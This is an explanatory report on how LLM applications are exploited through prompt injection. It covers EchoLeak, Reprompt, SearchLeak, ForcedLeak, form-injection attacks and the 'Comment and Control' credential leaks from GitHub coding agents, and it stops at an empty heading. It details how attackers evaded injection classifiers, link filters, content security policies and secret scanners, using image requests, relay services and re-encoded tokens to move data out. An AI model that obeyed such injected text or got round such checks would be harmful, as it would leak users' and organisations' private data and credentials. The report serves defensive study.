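# What happens beyond the model when LLM applications are exploited: leaked credentials, exposed data and unauthorised actions

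## How a language model comes to act for an attacker

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece and adding it. On its own, it can only write. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies have connected models to search engines, mailboxes, code repositories, customer databases and payment systems. An LLM application is a product that combines a model with the data, tools and permissions connected to it. An application that chooses and carries out actions in several steps, rather than only replying in text, is an agent.

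An attacker who manipulates a chatbot gets a rude or false answer if the chatbot isn't connected to other systems, but may get the emails in a mailbox if the model has access to it. Most of the damage then occurs in the connected systems, and the model is often only the attacker's entry point.

### One stream of text

When a person types a question into an LLM application, the model receives other text along with it. The developer's standing instructions usually come first, then the conversation so far, then any documents the application has fetched and the results of any actions it has taken. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this input as one continuous stream of tokens. These tokens are short pieces of text, unrelated to the access tokens, discussed below, that software uses to log in. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which show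 whether each stretch comes from the developer, the user, the model itself or an outside tool. Based on these tags, the model is supposed to give the developer's text priority over the user's and to treat text from a tool as information rather than instructions.

The tags, however, are only more text in the same stream. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this problem with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He was writing for security staff who, he thought, had drawn the wrong lesson from the older problem. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the user's input to the database separately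 so that it is never treated as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. Inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training makes a model more likely to respect the tags but doesn't guarantee it, and Ye and colleagues trace the remaining failures to models that judge where a text comes from largely by how it sounds.

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although the text's author has no authority to instruct the model. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the application and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the text sits in content that the application reads, such as an email, a web page or the title of a bug report, and the person using the application is the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake,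 Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and against tools that complete programmers' code. An attacker can leave the text on a public page and wait for a search to pick it up, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. David C gives an everyday example in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him.

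The indirect form also scales well for the attacker. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a single poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety rules so that it will, for instance, explain how to make napalm. People often confuse the two, and Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who do so tend to conclude that the problem belongs to the model's maker. But many injected instructions ask only for ordinary work that a model would not refuse, such as looking up a customer or sending an email. Brodt and colleagues note that an attacker who wants something of that sort may only need to get the text into the model's input, without a jailbreak. A failed attempt proves little, because a model's output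 varies from run to run and it may follow an instruction tomorrow that it ignores today.

### What surrounds the model

A model cannot send an email. It can produce text that says, in an agreed format, which tool to use and with what details, and the software around it can then do the sending. A request of this sort, made by the model and carried out by surrounding software, is a tool call. The sequence runs roughly as follows:

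1. The software gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools.
2. The model writes out a tool call, for example a search of the inbox for last week's invoices.
3. The software runs the search and adds the results to the stream.
4. The model reads the longer stream and writes either another tool call or a final answer.

The results in step 3 are often text that strangers wrote, so each round can bring in new instructions. The software in that step usually carries out whatever the model wrote, so it is the natural place for a check.

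Several other resources around the model last longer than one task. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists a memory of earlier sessions, a knowledge base of documents that the application searches for relevant passages, and the user's credentials. A credential is any secret that proves identity or permission to a computer system, such as a password. An API key is a secret string that lets software use a service, which usually bills the key's owner. An OAuth token lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. For example, a person creates one by clicking "Allow" when a scheduling app asks to see their calendar. Anyone with a copy of a key or token can usually use it, and the service may have no way to distinguish them from the legitimate holder.

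Agents often keep these secrets in an ordinary file on the same machine. A tool that the agent runs typically has no access to the user's conversation unless the agent passes it along. But according to Hu and colleagues, the tool inherits the agent's other privileges, including access to the files that store the agent's memory and credentials. A carelessly written or malicious tool can therefore read secrets it doesn't need.

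Some agents run unattended inside CI/CD workflows, the automated jobs that software teams use to test, build or publish software when something changes in a repository (the shared store of a project's code). Such an agent may read text from the public while the job holds the credentials for publishing. Exfiltration means moving data out of a system to a place the attacker can read.

### Boundaries, deputies and keys

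One weak point in such arrangements is the trust boundary, a term security engineers used long before language models. It is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and should be checked. At a bank counter, for example, anybody may fill in a withdrawal slip, but the teller checks the customer's identification before handing over any money.

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Similarly, a caretaker with a master key might let a stranger into a flat because the stranger says the tenant sent him. The stranger can then steal the television even though the lock works, because the caretaker is authorised to open the door.

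The term "confused deputy" comes from a "nearly true story" that Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. The compiler would also write debugging notes to any file the user named, and one user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the place for his notes. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy found no faulty line of code. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers granted the extra permission. The compiler was acting on both its own authority and the user's, and it could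 not specify which one it was using at a given moment.

Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass a single object that combined the file's name with the right to write to it. David C doubts that any remedy is complete for language models. He calls them an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what the models can do. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should keep only that party's privileges.

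This advice is a specific case of an older principle called least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its task needs. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, gives an example in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. An assistant only has to summarise incoming mail, but its developer picks an extension that can also send messages. A malicious email then gets the assistant to search the inbox and forward what it finds. An extension that could only read mail would have prevented the forwarding. OWASP also recommends that the systems behind the assistant check every request against their own security policy, so that they can refuse a request the model should not have made.

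### An invented example: the support assistant

Suppose an online bicycle shop installs an assistant to answer support tickets. The assistant reads every incoming ticket, holds a token for the customer database, which contains the names, addresses and orders of 40,000 people, and can send email from the shop's address to anyone.

On a normal day, a customer writes that her wheel has not arrived. The software adds her ticket to the model's input, and the model makes a tool call to look up her order. The software runs the query with the shop's token, and the model makes a second tool call to email her the delivery date.

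Then a stranger opens a ticket. Below a complaint about a saddle is a passage worded like a note from the shop's management, asking for all customer records to be sent to an outside address. If the model treats the passage as an instruction, it follows the same steps as before: it queries the database, receives the result and sends an email. The database accepts the query because the token is valid, and the mail server delivers the message because the assistant is allowed to send mail. Every component works as its makers intended, but the stranger has used the assistant to query a database he could not query himself.

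This ticket causes a leak because the assistant has permission to send email. Until the message goes out, the records have only moved from one part of the shop's systems to another. If the shop removes that permission, so that the assistant writes drafts and an employee sends them, the query may still run and put thousands of addresses in a draft, but they stay inside unless the employee sends the draft unread. However, email is seldom the only way out. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request will do, even one that only loads an image or shows a link for someone to click, because the stolen data can travel inside the web address. If the employee's screen loads remote images in drafts, the data can leak even if the draft is never sent. Letting the assistant reply only to the person who opened the ticket would not help either, because that person is the attacker.

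If the shop instead takes away the database token, the attacker has very little to steal, perhaps the text of the assistant's instructions. But he can still make the assistant send fraudulent messages to other people from the shop's genuine address. The shop also loses the feature it paid for, since the assistant can no longer look up where a wheel is.

The shop would do better to use a narrower token, so that the database returns only the orders of the customer who opened the ticket. The shop can enforce this limit in ordinary software that the model's output cannot change. A hostile ticket can then retrieve only the attacker's own order history. This applies the Willison and Bista rule, but it works only if the shop knows who the customer is. Otherwise, an attacker could open a ticket in another customer's name and retrieve that customer's orders.

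The remaining option is to stop the assistant from reading tickets and let it work only on questions that employees type. Strangers' text would then reach the model only if an employee pasted in a customer's message, but the assistant could no longer do the ticket work it was there for. Of the changes here, narrowing the token's permissions and having a person send messages would disrupt the shop least.

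### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry data out. The bicycle shop's assistant has all three, as did many real products for which Willison collected reports. The earliest was ChatGPT in April 2023, and reports on Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab's Duo chatbot came in the few weeks before he wrote. The vendors mostly fixed these products by blocking the route by which data could leave, which left the models as easy to trick as before.

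No vendor can do that for people who assemble their own agents, which has become easy. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to LLM applications, lets a user combine one supplier's mail reader with another's web browser, and nobody has examined the combination. Willison is scornful of products that promise to filter out most attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets through. He advises avoiding the combination altogether.

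Some suppliers have since moved in that direction. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing web requests, but OpenAI doesn't claim that it stops injections from arriving. Anthropic has focused more on the model and the controls around its actions. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its coding agent. Willison wrote in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that he would love to believe the problem is solved there, but asked for more independent confirmation.

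The trifecta covers only the theft of data through a model that has read an attacker's text. It leaves out unauthorised actions, a limit Willison acknowledged a few months later in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). If the bicycle shop's assistant can issue refunds, for example, an attacker can ask for one in a ticket. The shop could then lose money even though the attacker needed no private data and took no records. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is an attempt to cover such cases. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can communicate externally or change state, which means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, an order or a bank balance.

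Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all of these properties should have a person or some other reliable check approve its actions. People are poor at this. Anthropic had 1,053 paid developers supervise a coding agent and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6 per cent refused it. Anthropic ran the study in support of its own automatic alternative, which it said would have blocked 89 per cent, so the comparison is not neutral, but that is unlikely to fully explain such a low refusal rate.

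Willison welcomed Meta's rule but pointed out that its diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, even though this combination can do harm without any private data. For example, the bicycle shop's assistant can still send fraudulent emails without its database token.

An attacker can also run up a victim's bills without the full trifecta. Running a language model costs money for every request, and so do many of the services that agents call. Hu and colleagues' list of harms includes attackers using stolen credentials to make large volumes of requests at the owner's expense. The attacker doesn't need to read private data or move the victim's data elsewhere.

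The third gap is token theft that doesn't involve a model. If a thief finds the bicycle shop's database token in a badly protected backup, or steals it from the firm that supplied the assistant, he can log in from his own computer without submitting a ticket for the model to read. Removing one part of the trifecta from the assistant would not stop him, even though the token existed only because the shop wanted an assistant.

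### Five kinds of loss

Credentials are often the most valuable thing to steal because they give access to other systems. Coding agents revealed secret keys on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep and discuss their code. Thieves also took access tokens from Drift and Context.ai, two suppliers of AI products that connect to their customers' other accounts. Attacks can also expose personal or confidential data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported by researchers at Aim Labs, that let an attacker's email extract private material from the assistant. Another case of this kind involved Instagram's account recovery assistant and 20,225 accounts.

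Attackers target automated workflows because other people rely on what the workflows produce. In the compromise of Cline, a coding assistant, the attack began in the title of an issue (a public note reporting a problem) and reached a software release. Attackers also target transactions, which move money or other assets directly. For example, a public post led Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the trading bot Bankrbot to move cryptocurrency. Attackers can also run up usage bills. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, faced a $600,000 bill after someone stole a key.

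These losses are close to what practitioners generally worry about. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for LLM applications, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving an application more power than it needs. Uncontrolled consumption is lower on the list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

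The cases date from 2025 and 2026 and were chosen for their variety. They cover all five kinds of loss, and the model's part in them varies a great deal. In some, the attacker had to steer a model with words, while in others a stolen credential was enough. If every case began with a hostile email, the model would look like the whole problem. The cases are not a random sample, because victims and researchers decide which incidents become public, and losses that nobody noticed cannot appear.

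Each case can be examined by asking what the attacker controlled and which check was missing. At the bicycle shop, the attacker controlled the text of one ticket, and nothing between the model and the database checked whether the person who wrote it was entitled to the records.

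## One email and Microsoft 365 Copilot: the EchoLeak flaw

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found that one email to an employee could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, send company secrets to a stranger. The bicycle shop had no check between a stranger's ticket and its customer records. Microsoft had several between outside mail and company files, and the email got past all of them. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and on 11 June 2025 both made the matter public under the number CVE-2025-32711. (CVE is the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.)

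*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack for Aim Labs, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reviews it for an academic symposium. Reddy and Gujral used only public material and did not reproduce the attack, so the technical details depend on Aim Labs and on Microsoft's acknowledgement of the flaw.

### What Copilot reads

Copilot answers questions such as "summarise my recent emails" from the company's own material. For each question, the software around the model searches the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files and Teams chats, and the company's internal SharePoint sites. It has the same access to this material as the employee. It picks out the passages most relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model (OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Ravia) writes an answer from them. Engineers call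 this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

How Copilot judges relevance is not public. Ravia assumed the usual method, in which a separate model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The software converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It also splits long documents into pieces, each of which can match a different question.

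Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, including unopened emails.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

The attacker first has to get the email retrieved. The Aim Labs researchers considered sending many slightly misspelt versions of one text, which the model could still read but which would land in different places in the index. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, they found that a text and its altered copy could have a similarity of only 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Two phrases about greeting cards and the philosophy of science scored higher. The researchers did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they instead wrote one long email with sections that posed as guides to office subjects such as staff leave. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success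 rate, so it is hard to say how long a real attacker would have had to wait.

Then an employee asks an ordinary question, about leave for example, and the search places the email in the model's input beside internal documents. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee never has to open the email or click on anything, though she does have to use Copilot. The email was plain text, so spam and malware filters would have had little to flag. The retrieval step had no rule that separated outside mail from internal files.

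Microsoft's prompt injection classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise suspicious text, should have stopped the email before the model read it. Aim Labs got past them by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot, an assistant or AI. Business emails often contain requests to the reader, so this one looked normal. Ravia adds that a classifier needs many real injections in training, because injections can take almost any subject, tone or language, but good collections of them are scarce.

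The attacker's instructions had reached the model, but Copilot could not send emails, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. Aim Labs exploited how chat windows display answers. Models usually write in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and images, and the chat window turns this into a formatted page. A link's address can contain stolen data, and anyone who follows the link sends that data to the attacker. The email contained instructions to build such an address from the most sensitive item available.

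Microsoft had anticipated this trick, and Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. But Markdown has more than one way to write a link, and the filter recognised only the common one. Willison credited Microsoft for having the filter and thought the developers had forgotten the other notation.

The employee would have had to click a link, but a browser requests an image from its address as soon as it displays the page. Copilot's filter had the same gap for images as for links.

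The remaining control was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load a page's content. Copilot's page could load images only from permitted sites, most of them Microsoft's own, so the browser blocked requests to the attacker's server. The researchers then searched the permitted sites for a service that would fetch any address it received. SharePoint had one, but the employee would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Microsoft Teams had another that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams requested the attacker's address, which contained the secret. The attacker could then read the secret in the server's log.

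Copilot normally shows which documents an answer draws on, so a strange email among them might have alerted the employee. But the attacker had also written in the email that, for compliance reasons, it should not be mentioned, and Copilot left it out of the sources it showed. According to Reddy and Gujral, the most alarming thing the employee would have seen was a broken link or image.

### Why the permissions did not help

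Copilot opened only files that the employee was allowed to read, because Microsoft 365 checks the permissions of the person using Copilot. No part of the system checked whether the email's sender was allowed to read them, because he never requested a document. He supplied text, which the model applied to documents that the software had fetched for the employee.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which an attacker's instructions in an untrusted input make the model attend to trusted data in its context (everything in its input at that moment) without the user's explicit consent. He thinks an email from outside the organisation should not be able to refer to data from inside it. He compares the attack to a Unix program that runs with its owner's high privileges and so lets a less privileged program reach protected files. The idea is close to the confused deputy, since Hardy's compiler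 had the same weakness.

Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name, since a model has never been able to take account of where its text came from. Ravia defends the name by comparison with buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits. Programmers had long known about these, but he argues that separate terminology for overflows in one region, the stack, was essential to developing a specific defence against them. Willison seems right that the weakness is old, but the narrower term does describe something a defender could look for, namely outside text that gives instructions about data the text does not itself contain. Aim also had a commercial reason to promote the term, because it had developed a guardrail against scope violations.

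Under this definition, an attacker could take only what was in Copilot's context: the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. What the attacker got depended on what the employee asked. This is a serious leak, but a smaller one than free access to the company's files.

### Severity and the fix

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for such flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 ("high"). GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, breaks down both scores. In both, the attacker needs no account, the victim need not do anything and the loss of confidentiality is high. The first score is higher because Microsoft also judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an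 attacker could alter some data. The US database judged that neither was the case.

EchoLeak was not known to have been exploited in real attacks. Microsoft's advisory, as copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited and "fully mitigated", with nothing for customers to do, and says the entry was published only for transparency. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, on 14 June 2025, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Most of this evidence comes from Microsoft, which was well placed to know because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. But the advisory does not explain how Microsoft established that the flaw had not been exploited, and a victim would have been unlikely to notice an attack.

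Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. That is too strong, since they also report that nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. Willison had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products. Ravia more carefully writes that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious resource or could take only very restricted data, and that EchoLeak had neither limitation.

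Microsoft and the researchers also differ over what needed fixing. In its advisory, Microsoft treats EchoLeak as one flaw in one service, now closed. Ravia blames general design flaws that other RAG applications share. Both can be right, because Microsoft could close this route without changing the design. According to Reddy and Gujral, recent changes to Copilot strip the lesser-known links and embedded images from incoming outside content. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* adds that customers can stop Copilot from processing external emails, and that Microsoft plans a feature to keep it away from emails with sensitivity labels.

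Of these measures, excluding external email comes closest to addressing the underlying problem. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. But that would make Copilot less useful to, say, a sales team that relies on it mainly to keep track of what customers write. Their paper also has a table showing which defences would have stopped which steps of the attack. One sentence attributes the results to "our tests", but elsewhere they state that they ran no experiments, so the table is best read as reasoned opinion.

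### What happened in the following year

After the EchoLeak fix, Microsoft 365 Copilot had another information disclosure flaw in October 2025, which also scored 9.3 and needed no action from the user, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025). A third followed in March 2026, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) gives it a score of 7.1. Microsoft recorded no exploitation of either. Both entries attribute the flaw to command injection but do not describe the attack steps, so they show that the problem persisted but not which controls failed.

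Researchers described five other attacks more fully. Two targeted Agentforce, an AI agent platform from Salesforce, whose software companies use to keep customer records. Another targeted Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents.

| Attack | Disclosed | How the attacker's text got in | How the data could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | June 2025 | Email | Image request, forwarded by Teams |
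| ForcedLeak (Agentforce) | September 2025 | Public sales form | Request to an expired domain that was still on the approved list |
| Reprompt (Copilot Personal) | January 2026 | Address of a link | Copilot's own web requests |
| Form injection (Copilot Studio) | April 2026 | SharePoint form | Email sent by the agent |
| Form injection (Agentforce) | April 2026 | Public sales form | Email sent by the agent |
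| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | June 2026 | Address of a link | Image request, forwarded by Bing |

#### Reprompt and SearchLeak

Varonis, a company that sells data security software, reported both Reprompt and SearchLeak. Like EchoLeak, SearchLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reprompt affected Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant, and did not expose Microsoft 365 Copilot's business customers.

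Both begin with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Many AI services accept links containing a question, which the page fills in and runs as soon as it opens. An attacker can put instructions there instead and send someone the link. When the victim clicks it, the assistant follows the instructions in the victim's session, as though the victim had typed them. EchoLeak took effect only when the user asked a suitable question, whereas here the click starts the attack. Email filters are also unlikely to block the message, since the link does lead to Microsoft.

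Copilot Personal could fetch web pages, so an attacker could use it to send data out directly. A Microsoft safeguard removed sensitive data from the addresses Copilot requested. As Varonis' *Reprompt* explains, the safeguard covered only the first request, so Varonis had Copilot make each request twice. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase on the first attempt and sent it on the second.

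The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, each based on Copilot's previous answer. Varonis got Copilot to reveal the user's name, then their location, and later a summary of their last conversation. The process continued even after the user closed the tab. The original link contained only the first instruction, so inspecting it would not have shown what Copilot went on to reveal. Microsoft patched the flaw.

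SearchLeak was much closer to EchoLeak. It affected Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the instructions in the link told Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. As a defence, Microsoft marked up the answer so that the browser would show any image code as plain text. But Copilot displays its answer as the model writes it, and the software added this markup only when the answer was complete, after the browser had already requested the image.

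The content security policy should still have blocked the request, but it permitted images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given address, and its servers fetch that picture to do so. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server, with the email title in the address it requested. Teams had relayed the data in the same way in EchoLeak. Bing was on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025, so its permitted status had been public for a year before Varonis used it.

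Varonis's example took only the title of an email, but some services put login codes in the title. The company also lists other data an attacker might get, including salary data and acquisition plans, but it infers this from what Copilot can search. Varonis does not report that anyone used the flaw, and Microsoft has fixed it.

Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft had scored EchoLeak higher than the database did, so the scores are a poor guide to how similar the two attacks were.

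#### Forms on public websites

A public form lets strangers put text into a company's systems just as email does. In September 2025 the security company Noma showed this for Salesforce's Agentforce with an attack it named ForcedLeak. The attacker fills in a form meant for sales enquiries and hides instructions in the description field. Later an employee asks the agent to process the new enquiries, and the agent also carries out the hidden instructions. As in EchoLeak, a list of approved domains was supposed to stop data from leaving. One domain on Salesforce's list had expired, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that anyone could have bought it for as little as $5. Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing its list of trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

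That blocked the route by which data had been leaving, but evidently did not make the form safe. In April 2026 another company, Capsule Security, showed that an Agentforce agent would again take instructions from a public sales form, and this time could email the records out. Capsule found a similar problem in Copilot Studio, where text in a SharePoint form could make an agent send customer data to the attacker's address. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that both companies have patched these flaws. Microsoft assigned its flaw a CVE number, published in January 2026, with a severity score of 7.5.

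*Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the April findings as a realised harm in which the flaws were "exploited in practice". However, the entry is labelled as AI-generated, and Security Boulevard describes only what researchers showed attackers could have done.

### Which parts of the chain recurred

All of these attacks began with prompt injection, and each was possible because the assistant had the full lethal trifecta. The approved-list weakness recurred in ForcedLeak and SearchLeak. A list of trusted sites protects data only if every site on it keeps the same owner and does not pass requests on to others, and the people who maintain the list may not know whether this is true. Varonis advises companies to check their lists for sites that fetch web addresses on a user's behalf.

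The filters also failed in similar ways. Copilot's link filter covered one notation and missed another, its safeguard against leaks in web requests applied to the first request but not the second, and its protection against images took effect after the browser had loaded them. Developers can fix each of these ordinary programming mistakes, but a filter that removes only what they anticipated will probably have other gaps. Showing the model's answer as plain text from the first word would be safer, but users would lose working links and pictures.

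SearchLeak reused the automatically loaded image that had made EchoLeak zero-click, but the April form attacks did not use one. The agents in those attacks could send emails, so an attacker did not need a hidden image or a permitted site to forward the data. Aim Labs had to get around Copilot's link filter and content security policy only because Microsoft had not enabled Copilot to send email.

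## Coding agents that revealed secret keys on GitHub

Coding agents on GitHub often review strangers' code and answer their bug reports on public pages. An attacker who gets an agent to include a secret in one of its replies can read it there. The assistants from Microsoft and Salesforce worked inside a company, so an attacker also had to find a way to get the data out.

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, showed how to make three widely used agents reveal secret keys on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. He found the attack pattern in Anthropic's tool and tested the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He published the results on 15 April 2026 in a post that ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reproduces. The name "Comment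 and Control" is a pun on "command and control", the security term for the channel an attacker uses to direct machines he has taken over.

This was a demonstration, and none of the reports describes anyone using it to steal from a real project. OffSeq's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists no known exploitation. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* refers to flaws "already being exploited in the wild" but gives no example involving these agents. The compromise of Cline was a separate incident.

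### What the agents read and what they held

All three agents run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service. An outsider can start a job there, or provide input to one, by opening an issue, commenting on one, or sending a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code). The project's maintainers store the secrets a job needs with GitHub, which passes them to the job, often as environment variables. These are named values that a program can read and normally passes to every program it starts.

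| Agent | Task | Attacker's text | Secrets revealed | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Checks pull requests for security flaws | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key, GitHub token | Comment on the pull request, and the job's log |
| Gemini CLI Action | Handles issues and routine coding tasks | Title of an issue and comments on it | Gemini API key | Comment on the issue |
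| Copilot agent | Writes code for issues that people assign to it | Hidden part of an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub and Copilot tokens | File in a new pull request |

An agent needs some of these secrets to work at all. For example, Claude Code Security Review cannot call Anthropic's model without an Anthropic key, so the maintainers cannot simply remove the key the way the bicycle shop could remove its database token.

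### From a title to a public comment

Anthropic's tool copied the pull request's title into the model's input unchanged. Guan wrote a title that seemed to end the quoted material and continue with instructions to run certain commands. Nothing limited which tools the agent could use, so it ran the commands. Each command inherited the job's environment variables, and the output included the keys. The agent then reported the output as though it were a security finding, and the surrounding software posted the report under the pull request as usual.

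The secrets left through the agent's review comment. The maintainers could not have blocked that step without losing the review, which is the agent's purpose. The attacker also needed no server, because both the instructions and the secrets passed through GitHub. A copy of the output went into the job's log, which Guan considers a less noticeable route because few people look there.

Google's action had more safeguards. An academic paper also titled *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the action placed an outsider's text under a heading with a warning that it was untrusted, and let the agent run only commands on a short approved list. These measures did not prevent leaks. The approved commands could read files, which let the agent reach secrets held by its parent process, the program that had started it. Guan's own version of the attack added a fake section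 of "trusted" content after the real text of an issue, and Gemini posted its API key as a comment.

GitHub's Copilot agent had the most protection. Its software removed sensitive variables before running a command, scanned the agent's work for secrets before publishing it, and blocked connections to all but approved sites. Guan got past each of these:

- The filter cleaned the environment of the process that ran the commands, but the parent process and a helper process on the same machine kept the full set of secrets, and the agent could inspect both.
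- The scanner recognised GitHub tokens by their characteristic opening letters, which disappeared when the agent wrote the tokens in another encoding.
- The firewall had to allow GitHub, because the agent delivers its code there. The secrets left in an ordinary file in a pull request.

Data also left through an approved destination in EchoLeak. The attack on the Copilot agent, though, required a person to act, because the agent starts work only when somebody assigns it an issue. Guan hid his instructions in an HTML comment, a note in the page's source that GitHub does not display, so the person who assigned the issue saw only a harmless request.

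Fendley and colleagues describe another way to deceive that person. An attacker can submit harmless text, wait for a maintainer to approve it, and edit it before the agent fetches it, so the agent reads text that the maintainer never reviewed.

### Uses for a stolen key

A thief who copies an API key can run models at the owner's expense, as in the METR case, until the owner cancels the key. A stolen GitHub token is more dangerous to the project itself because, depending on the permissions that the maintainers gave the job, it may let the thief read private code, change files or alter a release that other people install. GitHub normally withdraws a job's automatic token when the job ends, so the thief would have to act quickly. The job may also hold longer-lasting secrets, such as passwords for a cloud service, and Guan warns that the agent could reveal these too.

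Not every project that used one of these agents was open to attack by strangers. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs triggered by a pull request from a fork, a copy of the project that an outsider controls. But it supplies them if the maintainers use the pull_request_target trigger instead, which most AI agent integrations require, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. Attacks can also come through comments or from people who already have some access to the project.

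Fendley and colleagues tried to find out how many projects were vulnerable. They call a workflow hijackable if an attacker's text enters the prompt, credentials are accessible while the job runs, and the agent can reach and disclose them. These conditions are close to Willison's lethal trifecta, with the job's own keys as the private data. Their tool, JAW, first traces the conditions in the workflow's code to see whether an outsider can start the agent. It then follows marked text through the job to see how it reaches the model, and tests which tools the agent can use. Finally, it rewrites the attack repeatedly until an attempt succeeds or the tool stops trying.

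Using this method, they found 4,174 hijackable workflows on GitHub, along with eight templates for n8n, another automation service. The findings covered 15 widely used actions, including official ones for Claude Code, Gemini, Qwen and Cursor. An attacker could have hijacked these workflows, but the count doesn't show how many were hijacked. The findings suggest that Guan's three cases were not peculiar to those three products, but they are not independent confirmation because Guan co-wrote the paper.

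### The vendors' replies

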